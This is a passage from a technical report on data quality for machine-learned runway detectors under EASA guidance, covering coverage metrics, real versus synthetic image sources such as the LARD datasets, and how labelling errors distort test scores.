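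The DLR group therefore measured the size of the mismatch. It used Cramér's V, given as √(χ²/n), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up P·log(P/Q) over all bins, with P the target share and Q the observed share. Both are zero for a perfect match. The researchers suggest treating a V of 0.4 or a divergence of 0.5 as failure and stress that neither limit comes from a regulator. Their results for five of the eight parameters were:

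| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | Even | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own climb rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Bearing of other aircraft | Even | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | Even | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

The altitude row shows that data can fill most of the bins and still not match the target distribution. The data covered nearly the whole range, but most of them lay within 500 ft of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target was much broader. A measure of representativeness can't be better than its target, and the researchers concede that this one may be wrong, since real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences. They set the target from expert knowledge, although their own procedure ranks that last, after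 real flight data, simulation and physical reasoning, in that order.

The published values of V also appear to be too small because of an extra divisor of √(k − 1), where k is the number of bins, or about 10 for 100 bins. For time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows would make χ² about 3, which would pass the test easily, yet the paper reports a clear rejection. Without the extra divisor, the V for altitude would be about 1.7 instead of 0.17, a clear failure instead of a "good" match. The two measures would then agree about altitude, climb rate and bearing, where the paper reports that they differ.

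An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues assign such bins a share of one in a million. The score depends on the share chosen: if seven of 100 equal bins were empty and the data were spread evenly over the rest, it would be about 0.58, a failure. With a share of one in 10,000, it would be about 0.25, which they class as moderate. They now propose to require data in every bin before calculating either measure.

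These comparisons each cover one parameter at a time. If every right bank in a data set came with a positive yaw and every left bank with a negative one, roll and yaw could each match their targets while half of their combinations were missing. The DLR group addresses this by checking representativeness first, then completeness, and repeating both checks after adding data. But if the target follows operational frequencies, adding rare combinations moves the data away from it. The cycle may therefore never end, which is another reason to keep two test collections.

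### Methods for whole images

No list of parameters can fully describe the background, and counting poses does not measure how well the data cover it. EASA therefore suggests several methods that use the images or features calculated from them.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A person can then inspect a plot of the data along the first two or three directions. EASA expects complete data to fill the plot evenly, and treats clusters and empty patches as possible signs of a gap. The plot can quickly reveal a missing block of data, but a full plot is weak evidence that the data are complete. With six independent and equally varied pose parameters, two directions capture only a third of the variation, and points that differ along the other directions can hide a gap.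 Even uniform data can look denser in the middle when projected at an angle. For images, the largest variation may be in overall brightness.

Entropy measures how varied the contents of a sample are. The entropy of an image's brightness values is low for a runway in plain fields and high for one in a city. EASA suggests that entropy can identify regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them. The result depends on which properties of the data are used. Brightness values alone don't record where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels would destroy the runway but leave the entropy unchanged.

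Sample similarity compares two data sets, for example by finding the closest training image to each test image. It can show that the test set contains scenes unlike any in training. It can also reveal near-duplicates, which would undermine the independence of the test. But two sets may resemble each other because both lack the same conditions. If the training and test images all came from X-Plane, they would look alike, and the comparison would not reveal that the detector does poorly on images from other programs.

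EASA also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. It must give a high probability for data that do and a low one for data that don't. Testing it takes less work because the data need no labels, but developers have to decide which data from outside the distribution to test it on.

### Why expert judgement remains necessary

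EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which of these methods could support an approval. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024, according to EASA. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reviews more than 80 references and identifies over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. These factors concern the ODD, the development process and other aspects of data quality.

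The MLEAP Consortium tested the methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones it knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. It obtained usable results for tables of numbers and for images, but none for numerical representations of speech. It dismissed few methods outright, but none could isolate the effect of even a few of the fifteen factors, mostly because they were designed for other purposes. The consortium describes the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis.

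EASA took this finding into Issue 02, which requires applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. This is realistic, but two competent teams could reach different verdicts on the same data. Experts choose the bins, the target distribution and the largest acceptable mismatch, and each choice can change the result, as the collision-avoidance figures show. An authority can at least require them to record these choices and their reasons before they see the scores.

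The consortium recommends using the ODD to plan the dataset and the trained model's errors to correct it. If a detector does badly at airports beside water, for example, developers can collect more images of such airports even when every cell count appears sufficient. They should look for these errors on the validation set, because EASA warns that correcting the data in response to test results may invalidate the test set, and they would then need a new, independent one.

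## Collecting data from real flights and from simulators

Under Objective DM-01 of Issue 02, the applicant should identify data sources and collect data from them in line with the ODD and the DQRs. Developers of a runway detector can equip an aircraft for test flights, put cameras on scheduled flights, render satellite pictures, use a flight simulator, or alter images they already have. They have to consider error as well as cost when choosing among these sources. EASA's list of causes of data error includes relying on a single source and using different cameras in development and in service.

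| Source | Cost | Control over conditions | Realism | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumented test flights | Highest per approach | Good for the flight path, none for the weather | Full, if the camera is the one that will enter service | Few airports, one camera, one season |
| Cameras on line flights | Low per approach, but labelling takes time | Almost none | Full, with the same condition | One airline's region, steady approaches |
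| Satellite renderings | Very low | Full for position and attitude, little for weather or night | Real ground, but sometimes flat or distorted | Airports with good pictures, clear days |
| Flight simulators | Very low | Full, including weather and night | Near-photographic, with modelled runways and textures | The style of one graphics program |
| Altered copies | Almost nothing | Only what image processing can change | Depends on the original | The same as the original |

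### Cameras on real aircraft

On a test flight, engineers can mount the camera they intend to sell and record the aircraft's position and attitude with every frame. They can also ask the crew to fly off the centreline or bank more than usual. However, each approach adds little variety. At 140 knots, an aircraft flies from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold in about 80 seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records some 2,400 images in that time, but they all show the same runway in the same light, through the same lens. The number of approaches and airports is therefore a better measure of variety in a data set from real flights than the number of images.

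In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) used part of Airbus's collection of real approach images to train a network that finds a runway's edges as well as its corners. Their training set contains 6,730 images from 230 approaches at 95 airports, averaging about 29 images per approach. Ten other airports supply 712 validation images, and another ten supply 683 test images. The collection includes night, varied weather and positions up to 1 km past the threshold, all of which LARD v2 leaves out. However, the training set averages only 2.4 approaches per airport, so it can show each airport in very few kinds of weather and light. The collection is also proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check it for a bias towards one region or season.

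Cameras on scheduled flights collect data without the cost of extra flying. They also record conditions roughly as often as the airline meets them, which suits a test set for estimating error in operation. But researchers cannot ask a crew carrying passengers to fly a 25-degree bank at 5,000 m. An airline that flies mainly around the Mediterranean would also supply few images of snowy fields, even over many years.

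### Rendered images

A virtual globe such as Google Earth shows the real surroundings of a runway, including roads and fields that no ODD can list in full, but its shadows and vegetation date from the day of the original photograph. Bougacha and colleagues note that virtual globes can't simulate clouds or changing weather and give little support for night scenes. Image quality also varies with satellite coverage, and Google Earth can deform parts of the scene. Flight simulators offer control over weather and light, but a person models the runway and chooses its textures, and a network can learn those choices.

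Rendering images is quick. Each of LARD v2's five sources took 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware to produce up to 30,000 images, or about two to five seconds per image. Labelling a whole source then took a few minutes, once the developers had corrected its runway coordinates. They could also choose how to distribute the aircraft's positions. The first LARD set clustered them around the middle of the approach, while the second spread them evenly over the permitted ranges. Developers can therefore use a simulator to build separate test sets for completeness and representativeness, and to generate images for combinations of conditions that have none.

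Discarding bad images can introduce bias. Of the roughly 29,400 images planned for each source, about 26,000 remained after cleaning for Flight Simulator but only 18,000 for Bing Maps. Some images were rejected because the camera was placed inside a hillside, so airports in mountains probably lost more images than those on plains. EASA lists data cleaning as a possible cause of error for this reason. Developers can check for this bias by comparing the share of images discarded for each airport and repeating the coverage counts after cleaning.

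### Altered copies of existing images

Developers can also make new training examples by altering existing ones, a method called data augmentation. EASA gives rotation, flipping and cropping as examples and allows applicants to use them where data are incomplete or unrepresentative. Fritsch and colleagues changed colours and contrast, added blur and shadows, and blanked out patches of the image. Blanking out patches makes a network less likely to rely on a single feature, such as the white stripes at the runway threshold.

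Some of these changes reproduce a flight condition quite well. If the camera points straight ahead, rotating the image about its centre has the same geometric effect as banking the aircraft, apart from the empty corners. Cropping and enlarging the image is a poorer substitute for flying closer, because it adds no detail and doesn't reproduce how the runway's outline changes during the approach. Flipping the image left to right produces an airport that doesn't exist, with mirrored runway numbers. The mirrored numbers may not matter for a detector that only draws boxes, but they would for one that also had to read them.

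Altered copies of existing images contain no information about what an unseen airport looks like. They also add little to a test set, because a hundred versions of one approach still cover only one approach. They can be used to test whether the detector tolerates blur, for example, but not how well it works at new airports.

### The first LARD set

The first version of LARD, released in 2023, shows how much harder it is to collect real images than rendered ones. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) describe its contents in *LARD*:

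| Part | Images | Runways | Airports | Images per runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training images | 14,433 | 32 | 16 | 451 |
| Synthetic test images | 2,221 | 79 | 40 | 28 |
| Real test images | 103 | 38 | 36 | 2.7 |

(The published total for the two test parts, 2,315, is nine lower than their sum.)

All the synthetic images came from Google Earth Studio, Google's tool for rendering camera flights over its globe. The developers wanted a few hundred training images per runway. They expected that thousands would be too similar to one another, and that a few dozen would miss rare positions and require someone to mark the corners of many more runways. As a result, the training set covers only 32 runways. LARD v2 covers many more, with far fewer positions for each.

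For the real images, Ducoffe and colleagues collected landing videos from the web, including YouTube, and asked for permission to use them. They extracted frames and marked the four corners of each runway by hand, which took so long that they stopped at 103 frames. The videos came with no record of the aircraft's position or the camera's properties, so the time left until landing has to serve as a rough measure of distance. The developers also assumed that any airliner on a real landing was inside the approach volume. This assumption is probably true of most frames, but nobody can sort the frames into the cells of an ODD or check them against a roll limit.

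Each source also gives its images features that have nothing to do with runways. In the real images, the runway tends to lie slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where cameras are mounted in the cockpit. The Google Earth images carry a watermark, which the developers expect users to remove by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom. Google doesn't disclose how it merges and adapts the satellite pictures, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this processing may also introduce biases.

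They divided the real images into ordinary cases, edge cases and images of five runways that also appear in the synthetic training set. The third group helps to separate failures caused by an unfamiliar airport from failures caused by the change from synthetic to real images. If a detector finds one of these runways in the renderings but misses it in the video, the change of image source is the likely cause, though the weather or the aircraft's position may also differ. At the average of 2.7 images per runway, however, five runways would supply only about 14 images.

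### Scores on LARD's real images

Later researchers used these parts to compare detectors. In *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) adapted YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, to find runways for fixed-wing drones. According to Bougacha and colleagues, they reported significant gains on the synthetic images and on both the ordinary and the edge-case real ones. This suggests that improvements in a detector's design can carry over from renderings to real video. But a gain over other detectors doesn't measure how much performance drops between synthetic and real images. Measuring that drop requires comparing a single detector's scores on both kinds, ideally with similar runways, distances and light.

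The small number of real images limits any such comparison. If a detector found the runway in 90 of the 103 images, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 92%. The uncertainty is larger for the edge cases alone, and some images show the same runway, which increases it further.

A single score for real and synthetic images would hide the problem almost entirely. Real images make up just over 4% of LARD's test set, so a detector that missed every real runway could still find about 95% of the runways overall. Zouzou, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, trained detectors on synthetic images and measured their accuracy on other synthetic images. They kept the real images for the mixed test set and used a fifth of that set to study how to put statistical margins around the predicted boxes.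 If they drew that fifth at random, it contained about 20 real images, which is too few to establish whether the margins hold for a real camera, though they may be sound for the mixture as a whole.

### One source, four or five

LARD v2 contains no real images, but it allows a more controlled experiment on changes in appearance because it includes the same view of the same runway in up to five renderings, each from a different source. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings. Five were trained on a single source each, five on all but one source, and one on all five. The main score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed runways, false detections and box accuracy. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area covered by the two boxes.

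The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, including when compared with detectors trained on four, which suggests that each source contributed something. The only exception in the separate results was on Flight Simulator images, where the detector trained without Google Earth did better than the one trained on all five sources. Adding a source can therefore make a detector slightly worse on images from another source, even when it improves the average score.

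Among the single sources, X-Plane transferred poorly and Google Earth Studio did best. The researchers attribute Google Earth's result to its mix of satellite pictures and three-dimensional scenery, which makes it partly resemble both the flat globes and the simulators. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by rendering the same views without the three-dimensional buildings.

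The detector trained on all five sources performed better, but it also had roughly five times as many training images as each single-source detector. The extra images added few new runways because they showed the same airports from the same positions, but the experiment still doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A fairer comparison would train a five-source detector on a fifth of the images from each source. The original five-source detector had also been trained on every source in the test, whereas each single-source detector was tested on four new ones.

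The detectors trained on four sources give a better idea of how a detector would perform on a new source, because each can be tested on the one left out of its training. Their scores came close to those of the five-source detector, but some of the omitted sources closely resembled a source in the training data, as Bing Maps resembled ArcGIS. Images from a real camera may not resemble any of the training sources. They also contain lens distortion, sensor noise, haze, glare and windscreen reflections, and all of LARD v2's images show good weather. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one kind of rendering to another, and how much performance would drop on a real approach remains unknown.

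Bougacha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by de Frutos Carro and colleagues for the view that simulated data alone are inadequate for training and validating navigation systems in complex airport environments. Fritsch and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their training, validation and test images from real approaches.

### Measuring the loss on real images

To find out how many real images a project needs, engineers can set aside a test set of real approaches at airports absent from training. They train one detector on synthetic images alone, train others with 10, 50 or 200 real approaches added, and score each on the same test set. If the score stops rising after 50 approaches, more flights of the same kind are probably a waste of money, although flights in different weather may still help. The engineers should count approaches rather than frames, since hundreds of frames from one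 landing may add little. They should also train a detector on the real approaches alone to learn whether the synthetic images helped.

A second method compares real images with matching simulated ones. LARD v2's generator accepts recorded flight paths, such as those from ADS-B, the signal by which aircraft broadcast their position, so engineers could render a copy of each real approach and compare the detector's boxes frame by frame. The broadcasts don't include pitch, so the aircraft's attitude would have to come from its own recorder. With position, attitude and runway the same in both images, any remaining difference would be due to the appearance of the scene, including the weather.

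Ducoffe and colleagues published one such pair, a frame from a real landing beside its Google Earth copy. They note that the runway's surroundings look very similar, although the weather differs. This similarity is useful for checking the geometry, but it is weak evidence that a detector will produce similar outputs for both images, because a network may depend on fine textures that people overlook, as the X-Plane results suggest.

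### Real data for the test, with one exception

EASA is stricter about the source of test data than about training data. It lets applicants fill gaps in their data with synthetic examples, but for safety-related applications it says the test set should "ideally" come from real data. Synthetic data can complement the test set where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope (the speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres it can safely fly). This difference is reasonable because testing on real images would reveal whether unrealistic training images had made a detector worse. If the test images were unrealistic, the problem could go unnoticed until the detector was in service.

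LARD v2 would not meet this preference on its own. However, EASA sets no minimum share of real data, and the word "ideally" leaves room for negotiation. An applicant might use real flights to estimate performance in common conditions and renderings for rare combinations, such as a steep bank far from the runway. The weakness is that the evidence for rare conditions would come from renderings, which are less realistic, and real flights couldn't check it.

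One partial remedy is to test the detector on real and rendered images of the same approaches. Suppose it misses 1% of runways in both when the wings are nearly level. A 3% miss rate in renderings of steep banks is then somewhat credible. If it instead missed 5% in the real images and 1% in the renderings, the renderings would be too easy, and the true miss rate in steep banks would probably be well above 3%. Even if the rates match in level flight, they may differ in steep banks, where motion blur, for example, may be worse.

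EASA wants applicants to trace every data set back to its source through repeatable steps. If the data come from another organisation, the applicant may treat a later stage as the origin, but must explain how the supplier managed the data up to that point. For satellite images that Google has merged by an undisclosed method, an applicant could record the version of the rendering program and the date of rendering, but could hardly explain the earlier steps.

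Surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slower but very accurate calculation, are the exception to the preference for real test data. One example is the small network that reproduces a collision-avoidance table. EASA accepts that some of the data for such a network, including the test set, could come entirely from the high-fidelity model, whose output is the right answer by definition. Developers still have to choose inputs that cover the ODD, and the network will copy any error in the original model, so someone must already have checked that model against reality. A runway detector trained on X-Plane doesn't qualify, however good the simulator's graphics, because its task is to find real runways.

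## Labelling the data and measuring label errors

Under objective DM-02-SL of Issue 02, the applicant has to ensure that the image labels meet the DQRs, whether people or a program produced them. Training uses every label as if it were correct, so the detector can learn errors in the training labels. Errors in the test labels distort the score that an authority relies on.

### Where labels come from

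The most direct way to label data is by hand, as Ducoffe and colleagues did for LARD's real images. They marked the runway's corners because a person can do this in any picture, even without data on the camera. They acknowledge that corners become unreliable when something hides part of the runway, and that small corner errors can distort the estimate of the aircraft's position.

For a rendered image, the camera's position and attitude are on file, so a program can project the runway's known coordinates into the picture. It calculates how far a corner lies ahead of the camera (Z) and to one side (X), and places the corner

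u = f · X / Z

pixels from the middle of the image. The factor f depends on the camera. For LARD v2's images, which are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, it is 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. The same formula, with height in place of X, gives the vertical position.

Projection tends to be more accurate than hand labelling early in the approach and less accurate late in it. Clicking errors are fairly constant in pixels, whereas coordinate errors are constant in metres. One pixel corresponds to 6.8 m at a distance of 6,000 m but only 0.3 m at 280 m. If clicks are typically off by one pixel and coordinates by 3 m, projection is more accurate beyond about 2,700 m, and hand labelling is more accurate closer in.

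A program can also generate labels from the image itself. ALINA, an algorithm for labelling painted lines, works on taxiway markings. Ganeriwala and Bhattacharyya (2025) applied it to runways in *Runway vs. Taxiway*, but it often labelled the horizon or other parts of the background instead. Adjusting its colour thresholds and the region it searched helped only a little. An automatic labeller therefore needs to be checked again whenever the type of scene changes, especially since its mistakes tend to repeat from image to image.

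For other functions, a more accurate sensor can supply the labels, such as a working probe that records airspeed, but the sensor's error must be small compared with the accuracy that the applicant wants to demonstrate. Several experts can vote on labels that require judgement, such as whether a mark on the fuselage is a dent. The MLEAP Consortium aimed for 95% accuracy in its damage-detection task. If 5% of the damage labels were wrong, even a perfect model would score about 95%, so the labels for such a test need to be far more accurate than the target. Labels that depend on a later event, such as the failure of an engine part, cannot be obtained for parts that mechanics replace before they fail.

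### Five kinds of label error

The effect of an error depends on its pattern as well as its size.

| Kind | Runway example | Effect on training | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Clicks scatter by a pixel or two around the corner | Mostly averages out over many images | Makes the detector look worse than it is |
| Systematic | Every corner at an airport is 3 m too far left | The detector learns the offset | None, if the test labels have the same offset |
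| Boundary | One person's box ends at the paint, another's at the edge of the pavement | Makes the edges of predicted boxes less certain | Lowers scores that require tight boxes |
| Timing | The label describes where the aircraft was a moment earlier | Adds an offset that grows in turns | Can turn correct boxes into misses |
| Omission | A distant runway has no box | Teaches the detector to ignore distant runways | Counts correct detections as false ones |

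One kind of label error can turn into another. For example, if all labellers follow the same debatable rule about where the runway ends, they will no longer disagree about the boundary, but their labels will share a systematic error.

Even a small timing error can misplace a label. Suppose that during a test flight the recorded attitude lags the camera by a tenth of a second. At 140 knots, the aircraft moves about 7 m forward in that time, which hardly changes an image of a runway 6,000 m away. But if the aircraft is also turning at 3 degrees per second, its heading changes by 0.3 degrees and the projected label lands 4.6 pixels to one side. A 45 m wide runway is less than seven pixels wide at that distance, so the wrong label and the true box would share only about 18% of their combined area. A test that requires 50% would count a perfect detection as a miss. Rendered images avoid this problem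 because the scene stays still while the program draws it.

Labels can also be years out of date. Airports repaint and move runway markings, so coordinates that were correct in an old survey may not match a recent picture.

### What a labelling specification contains

EASA expects the applicant to write, refine and review a set of annotation requirements. An applicant may pay another company to label the data, but must then decide which DQRs that supplier has to meet. Under DM-07-3, EASA lists annotation errors among the causes of incorrect data, especially when a team labels by hand. It asks applicants to take special care when checking the labels that serve as ground truth.

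For a runway detector, the written rules have to settle questions such as these:

- Does the corner lie at the edge of the white stripes or at the edge of the pavement?
- Does a runway get a box if cloud or the edge of the image cuts part of it off, and does the box cover the hidden part?
- How small may a runway be before labellers should leave it out?
- What should they do with closed runways and those under construction?

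Nobody anticipates every question that labelling rules need to answer. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which draws on 19 interviews about labelling for self-driving systems, reports problems including ambiguous rules, edge cases, and requirements that changed during the work. When a rule changes, existing labels still follow the old version. Developers should therefore store the version of the rules with each label so that they can find and redo the affected ones.

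New labellers can practise on images with agreed answers before they start on real data. After that, a common check is to have two people label the same images without seeing each other's work. Their raw rate of agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose 95% of images contain a runway, and the two labellers agree on 96% of them. They would agree on 90.5% even if each answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

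κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it comes to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too low for a question as simple as whether a runway is there. For boxes and corners, the distance between the two marks is more informative. Its average shows whether one person consistently marks further left than the other, and its spread shows how much both of them scatter.

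Double labelling also gives an estimate of how many objects both labellers missed. If one person finds 950 runways, the other finds 940, and 900 appear on both lists, they have found 990 between them. If they overlook runways independently, the total is about 950 × 940 / 900, or 992, so about two runways are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because two people tend to overlook the same faint and distant runways.

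High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since two people can follow the same wrong rule. An expert can audit the labels by checking a random sample with a more accurate method. If the expert checks 300 labels and finds no errors, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. The sample should include enough distant and steeply banked views to estimate the error rate separately for each.

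A contract with a labelling company can set acceptance limits based on these checks. For example, it might require the applicant to audit 500 random images from each batch and return the batch if corners are off by more than one pixel on average or if more than two runways have no box. The applicant should choose the sample, since the labelling company could otherwise send its best work.

### How LARD v2 relocated its runways

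LARD v2's labels began with a free database of runway corners around the world. The coordinates were typically a few metres off, and further off where an airport had renewed its markings or a satellite image was misaligned. The position of a runway also differs between image sources. Bougacha and colleagues could not extract the correct positions from the sources themselves, because the virtual globes show a runway only as part of the ground imagery, and the simulators' own data were inaccessible, poorly documented or not good enough.

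They therefore measured the corners again in each source, in four steps:

1. They placed a virtual camera at a fixed height above the centre of each runway threshold, looking straight down and aligned with the runway.
2. They reviewed the pictures by hand and discarded those with no visible runway or no threshold stripes.
3. They marked the stripes by hand in 500 pictures and trained a YOLO detector on them. The detector then drew a box around the stripes in each picture, and the two lower corners of the box served as the corners of the runway.
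4. They ran the projection backwards, from pixels to latitude and longitude, using the known position and properties of the camera.

Each source has its own table of coordinates, and the labelling program uses the table for the image's source. This design is sensible because a single table would have been wrong for at least four of the five sources. It also means that one machine-learned detector helped produce the labels for another, so the first detector's errors can carry over to the second in several ways.

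The 500 hand-drawn boxes may be biased. If the people who drew them left a small margin around the paint, the detector would learn to leave it too, at every airport. The labels also use the stripes as a reference, and on many runways the outer stripes stop short of the edge of the pavement. The label then marks the corner of the paint, which must not be treated as the corner of the runway in the later geometry. Finally, the camera's height may differ from the assumed value. If it were 2% higher, each corner of a 45 m runway would end up 0.45 m too close to the centreline.

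Random errors in the detector's boxes also matter. All 30 views of a runway in a given source share one corner measurement, so an error that varies randomly between runways is the same in every view of one runway, and adding more views of that runway would not average it out. Worn or unusual stripes are the most likely to cause such errors, since there may be few examples of them among the 500.

Bougacha and colleagues describe the new coordinates as highly accurate but do not state how much error remains. Someone could measure it by marking the corners by hand in 200 randomly chosen overhead pictures that were not used to train the detector, then comparing them with the new coordinates. If the differences had a standard deviation of half a metre, the average offset would be known to within about 7 cm. Averaging the differences separately for each source would show whether the detector was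 biased on any of them.

### What three metres look like in the image

The projection formula shows what would have happened without this calibration. The table assumes a 45 m runway and an aircraft on the centreline, on a 3-degree approach path:

| Distance before threshold | Width of the runway | Shift from a 3 m error sideways | Shift from a 3 m error along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 0.02 pixels |
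| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 2.7 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 9.5 pixels | 1.0 pixel |

A sideways error matters far more than an error along the runway, which barely moves the threshold in the image because the viewing angle is shallow. An altitude error of 3 m would be as serious as a sideways error of the same size, since it would move the threshold up or down by the same number of pixels.

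The shift and the runway grow together in the image as the aircraft approaches, so the error is always one fifteenth of the runway's width. For a box moved 3 m sideways, the overlap with the true box is 42/48, or 87.5% of their combined area, at any distance. Every correct box would therefore pass a test that requires 50% overlap, leaving the error undetected, but would fail one that requires 90%. LARD v2's scores fall as the required overlap rises, from an mAP of 0.97 at 50% to 0.81 at 75% for the detector trained only on runways inside the ODD. Detectors generally score lower at stricter limits, so this drop is not evidence of bad labels. Label error could account for part of it, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the scores alone.

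The error has more serious consequences later in the system. If the second stage learns corners that are 3 m too far left, the aircraft's calculated position will be about 3 m off. At 280 m from the threshold, LARD's approach volume allows only 15 m to either side.

### How wrong test labels hide performance

The effect on a test score is simplest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a runway. Let e be the model's true error rate and h the share of wrong labels, and suppose the two kinds of error occur independently. The test records an error when the model is wrong and the label right, or the model right and the label wrong. If both are wrong, they agree and the test counts the answer as correct. The measured error rate is therefore

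e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h = e + h − 2eh

If a model's true error rate is 0.1% and 1% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Halving the model's true error rate would lower the measured rate only from 1.10% to 1.05%. A developer could easily attribute such a small drop to chance and discard the improvement.

Subtracting the label error from the measured error doesn't help much, because the label error is itself an estimate. If an audit of 1,000 labels found ten wrong, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The model's own error could then be between zero and nearly 0.6%.

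It is better to recheck the images on which the model and the label disagree. In a test set of 10,000 images there would be about 110, and an expert would find the label wrong in 100 of them and the model wrong in ten. This takes little time, but it assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. People and models often get the same hard images wrong. Suppose the labellers overlooked 100 runways and the model missed 60 of the same ones, plus ten others. Its true error would be 0.7%. The test would count the ten other misses and, wrongly, the 40 unlabelled runways that the model found, so the measured error would be only 0.5%. Correcting only the disagreements would lower the figure to 0.1%, because the model and the label agree on the 60 shared errors. The expert therefore also needs to check a random sample of images on which the model and the label agree.

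### Why a shared error is invisible

A systematic error is worse, because the test may show no sign of it. Suppose each label gives the runway's true sideways position y plus a constant offset b and a random error r that averages zero. With enough data and the usual squared-error loss, the model learns to predict y + b. Compared with test labels that have the same offset, its error is

(y + b) − (y + b + r) = −r

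and b has cancelled out. The random part, which did little harm in training, still counts against the model, while the real fault disappears. With an offset of 3 m, the test would report an average sideways error of zero and the aircraft would be 3 m from where the system placed it.

Even when the data are split by airport, both halves can contain the same label errors if the same calibration detector placed the corners in both. For safety-related applications, EASA wants a test set that shares no data point with the training and validation sets, but a data set can meet that condition even when all its labels come from a single flawed procedure. An applicant can address this problem by requiring a second labelling method for at least part of the test set.

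For LARD, someone could mark the runway corners by hand in a few hundred close-range views. At 280 m, a one-pixel click error corresponds to 0.3 m, so a consistent offset of 3 m would be obvious. For real flights, a ground survey of the corners would be a good independent reference. Neither method would help if the written labelling rules specified the wrong point, because every method would use that point.

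### Measured error rates

How common are wrong labels in practice? In Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, the evidence comes from four widely used data sets: Cityscapes and KITTI, which show street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday ones. Annotators marked every object they could find over three rounds, two of them in turn drew or corrected each box, and at least 11 voted on what it contained. The researchers then compared the results with the original labels. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original labels, first for all objects and then for clear ones, which were at least 40 pixels high and had at least 80% support for their class:

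| Data set | Missing, all | Missing, clear | Misaligned, all | Misaligned, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |

Wrong class labels were much rarer, at 2.6% or less. The highest figures partly reflect labelling conventions, because KITTI and COCO deliberately leave some regions or groups without individual boxes. Missing boxes are the main problem across all objects, as Penquitt and colleagues conclude, but among clear objects, misaligned boxes are more common in three of the four data sets.

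The effect of object size on labelling errors in street scenes is relevant to runway images, although the error rates can't be carried over. On a 3-degree approach, a 3,000 m runway is less than 40 pixels high in a LARD v2 image taken from about 1,300 m or farther away, which covers more than four fifths of the approach. People labelling such images by hand would mostly be labelling small objects, which are the ones most often missed. Experts who reviewed samples of the images found that even the labels from the careful new procedure missed between 3.8% and 11.6% of visible objects, compared with 11.1% to 41.5% for the original labels.

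The study also found that, on some data sets, annotators who saw a proposed class were more likely to choose it than those who saw none. The effect was clear for Pascal VOC and weak or absent for KITTI. This bias matters for any project in which people confirm a program's suggestions, so anyone who audits LARD's corners should mark them before seeing the detector's box.

Detectors' scores changed considerably with the new labels, but Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. That would be reassuring for a developer who only wants to choose the best model, though not for an authority that needs the actual error rate. LARD v2 suggests that even the ranking can depend on the labelling rules. Besides the detector trained only on runways inside the ODD, Bougacha and colleagues trained another that also learned those in the band just beyond it. They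 then scored both on the same images under two rules:

| Runways that count as correct answers | Detector trained inside the ODD | Detector trained inside and just beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Inside and just beyond | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Changing only the list of correct answers reversed the ranking of the two detectors. Under the narrower rule, the second detector lost points for finding plainly visible runways. These omissions were deliberate, but accidental ones have the same effect if they follow a pattern, such as a missing box on every distant parallel runway.

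Wrong labels in the training set can also make training less repeatable. EASA names labelling errors as one possible disturbance under objective LM-11, which covers the stability of the learning algorithm. An applicant could add artificial errors at the rate found in the audit, train several times and measure how much the detector's results vary.

### Searching for label errors automatically

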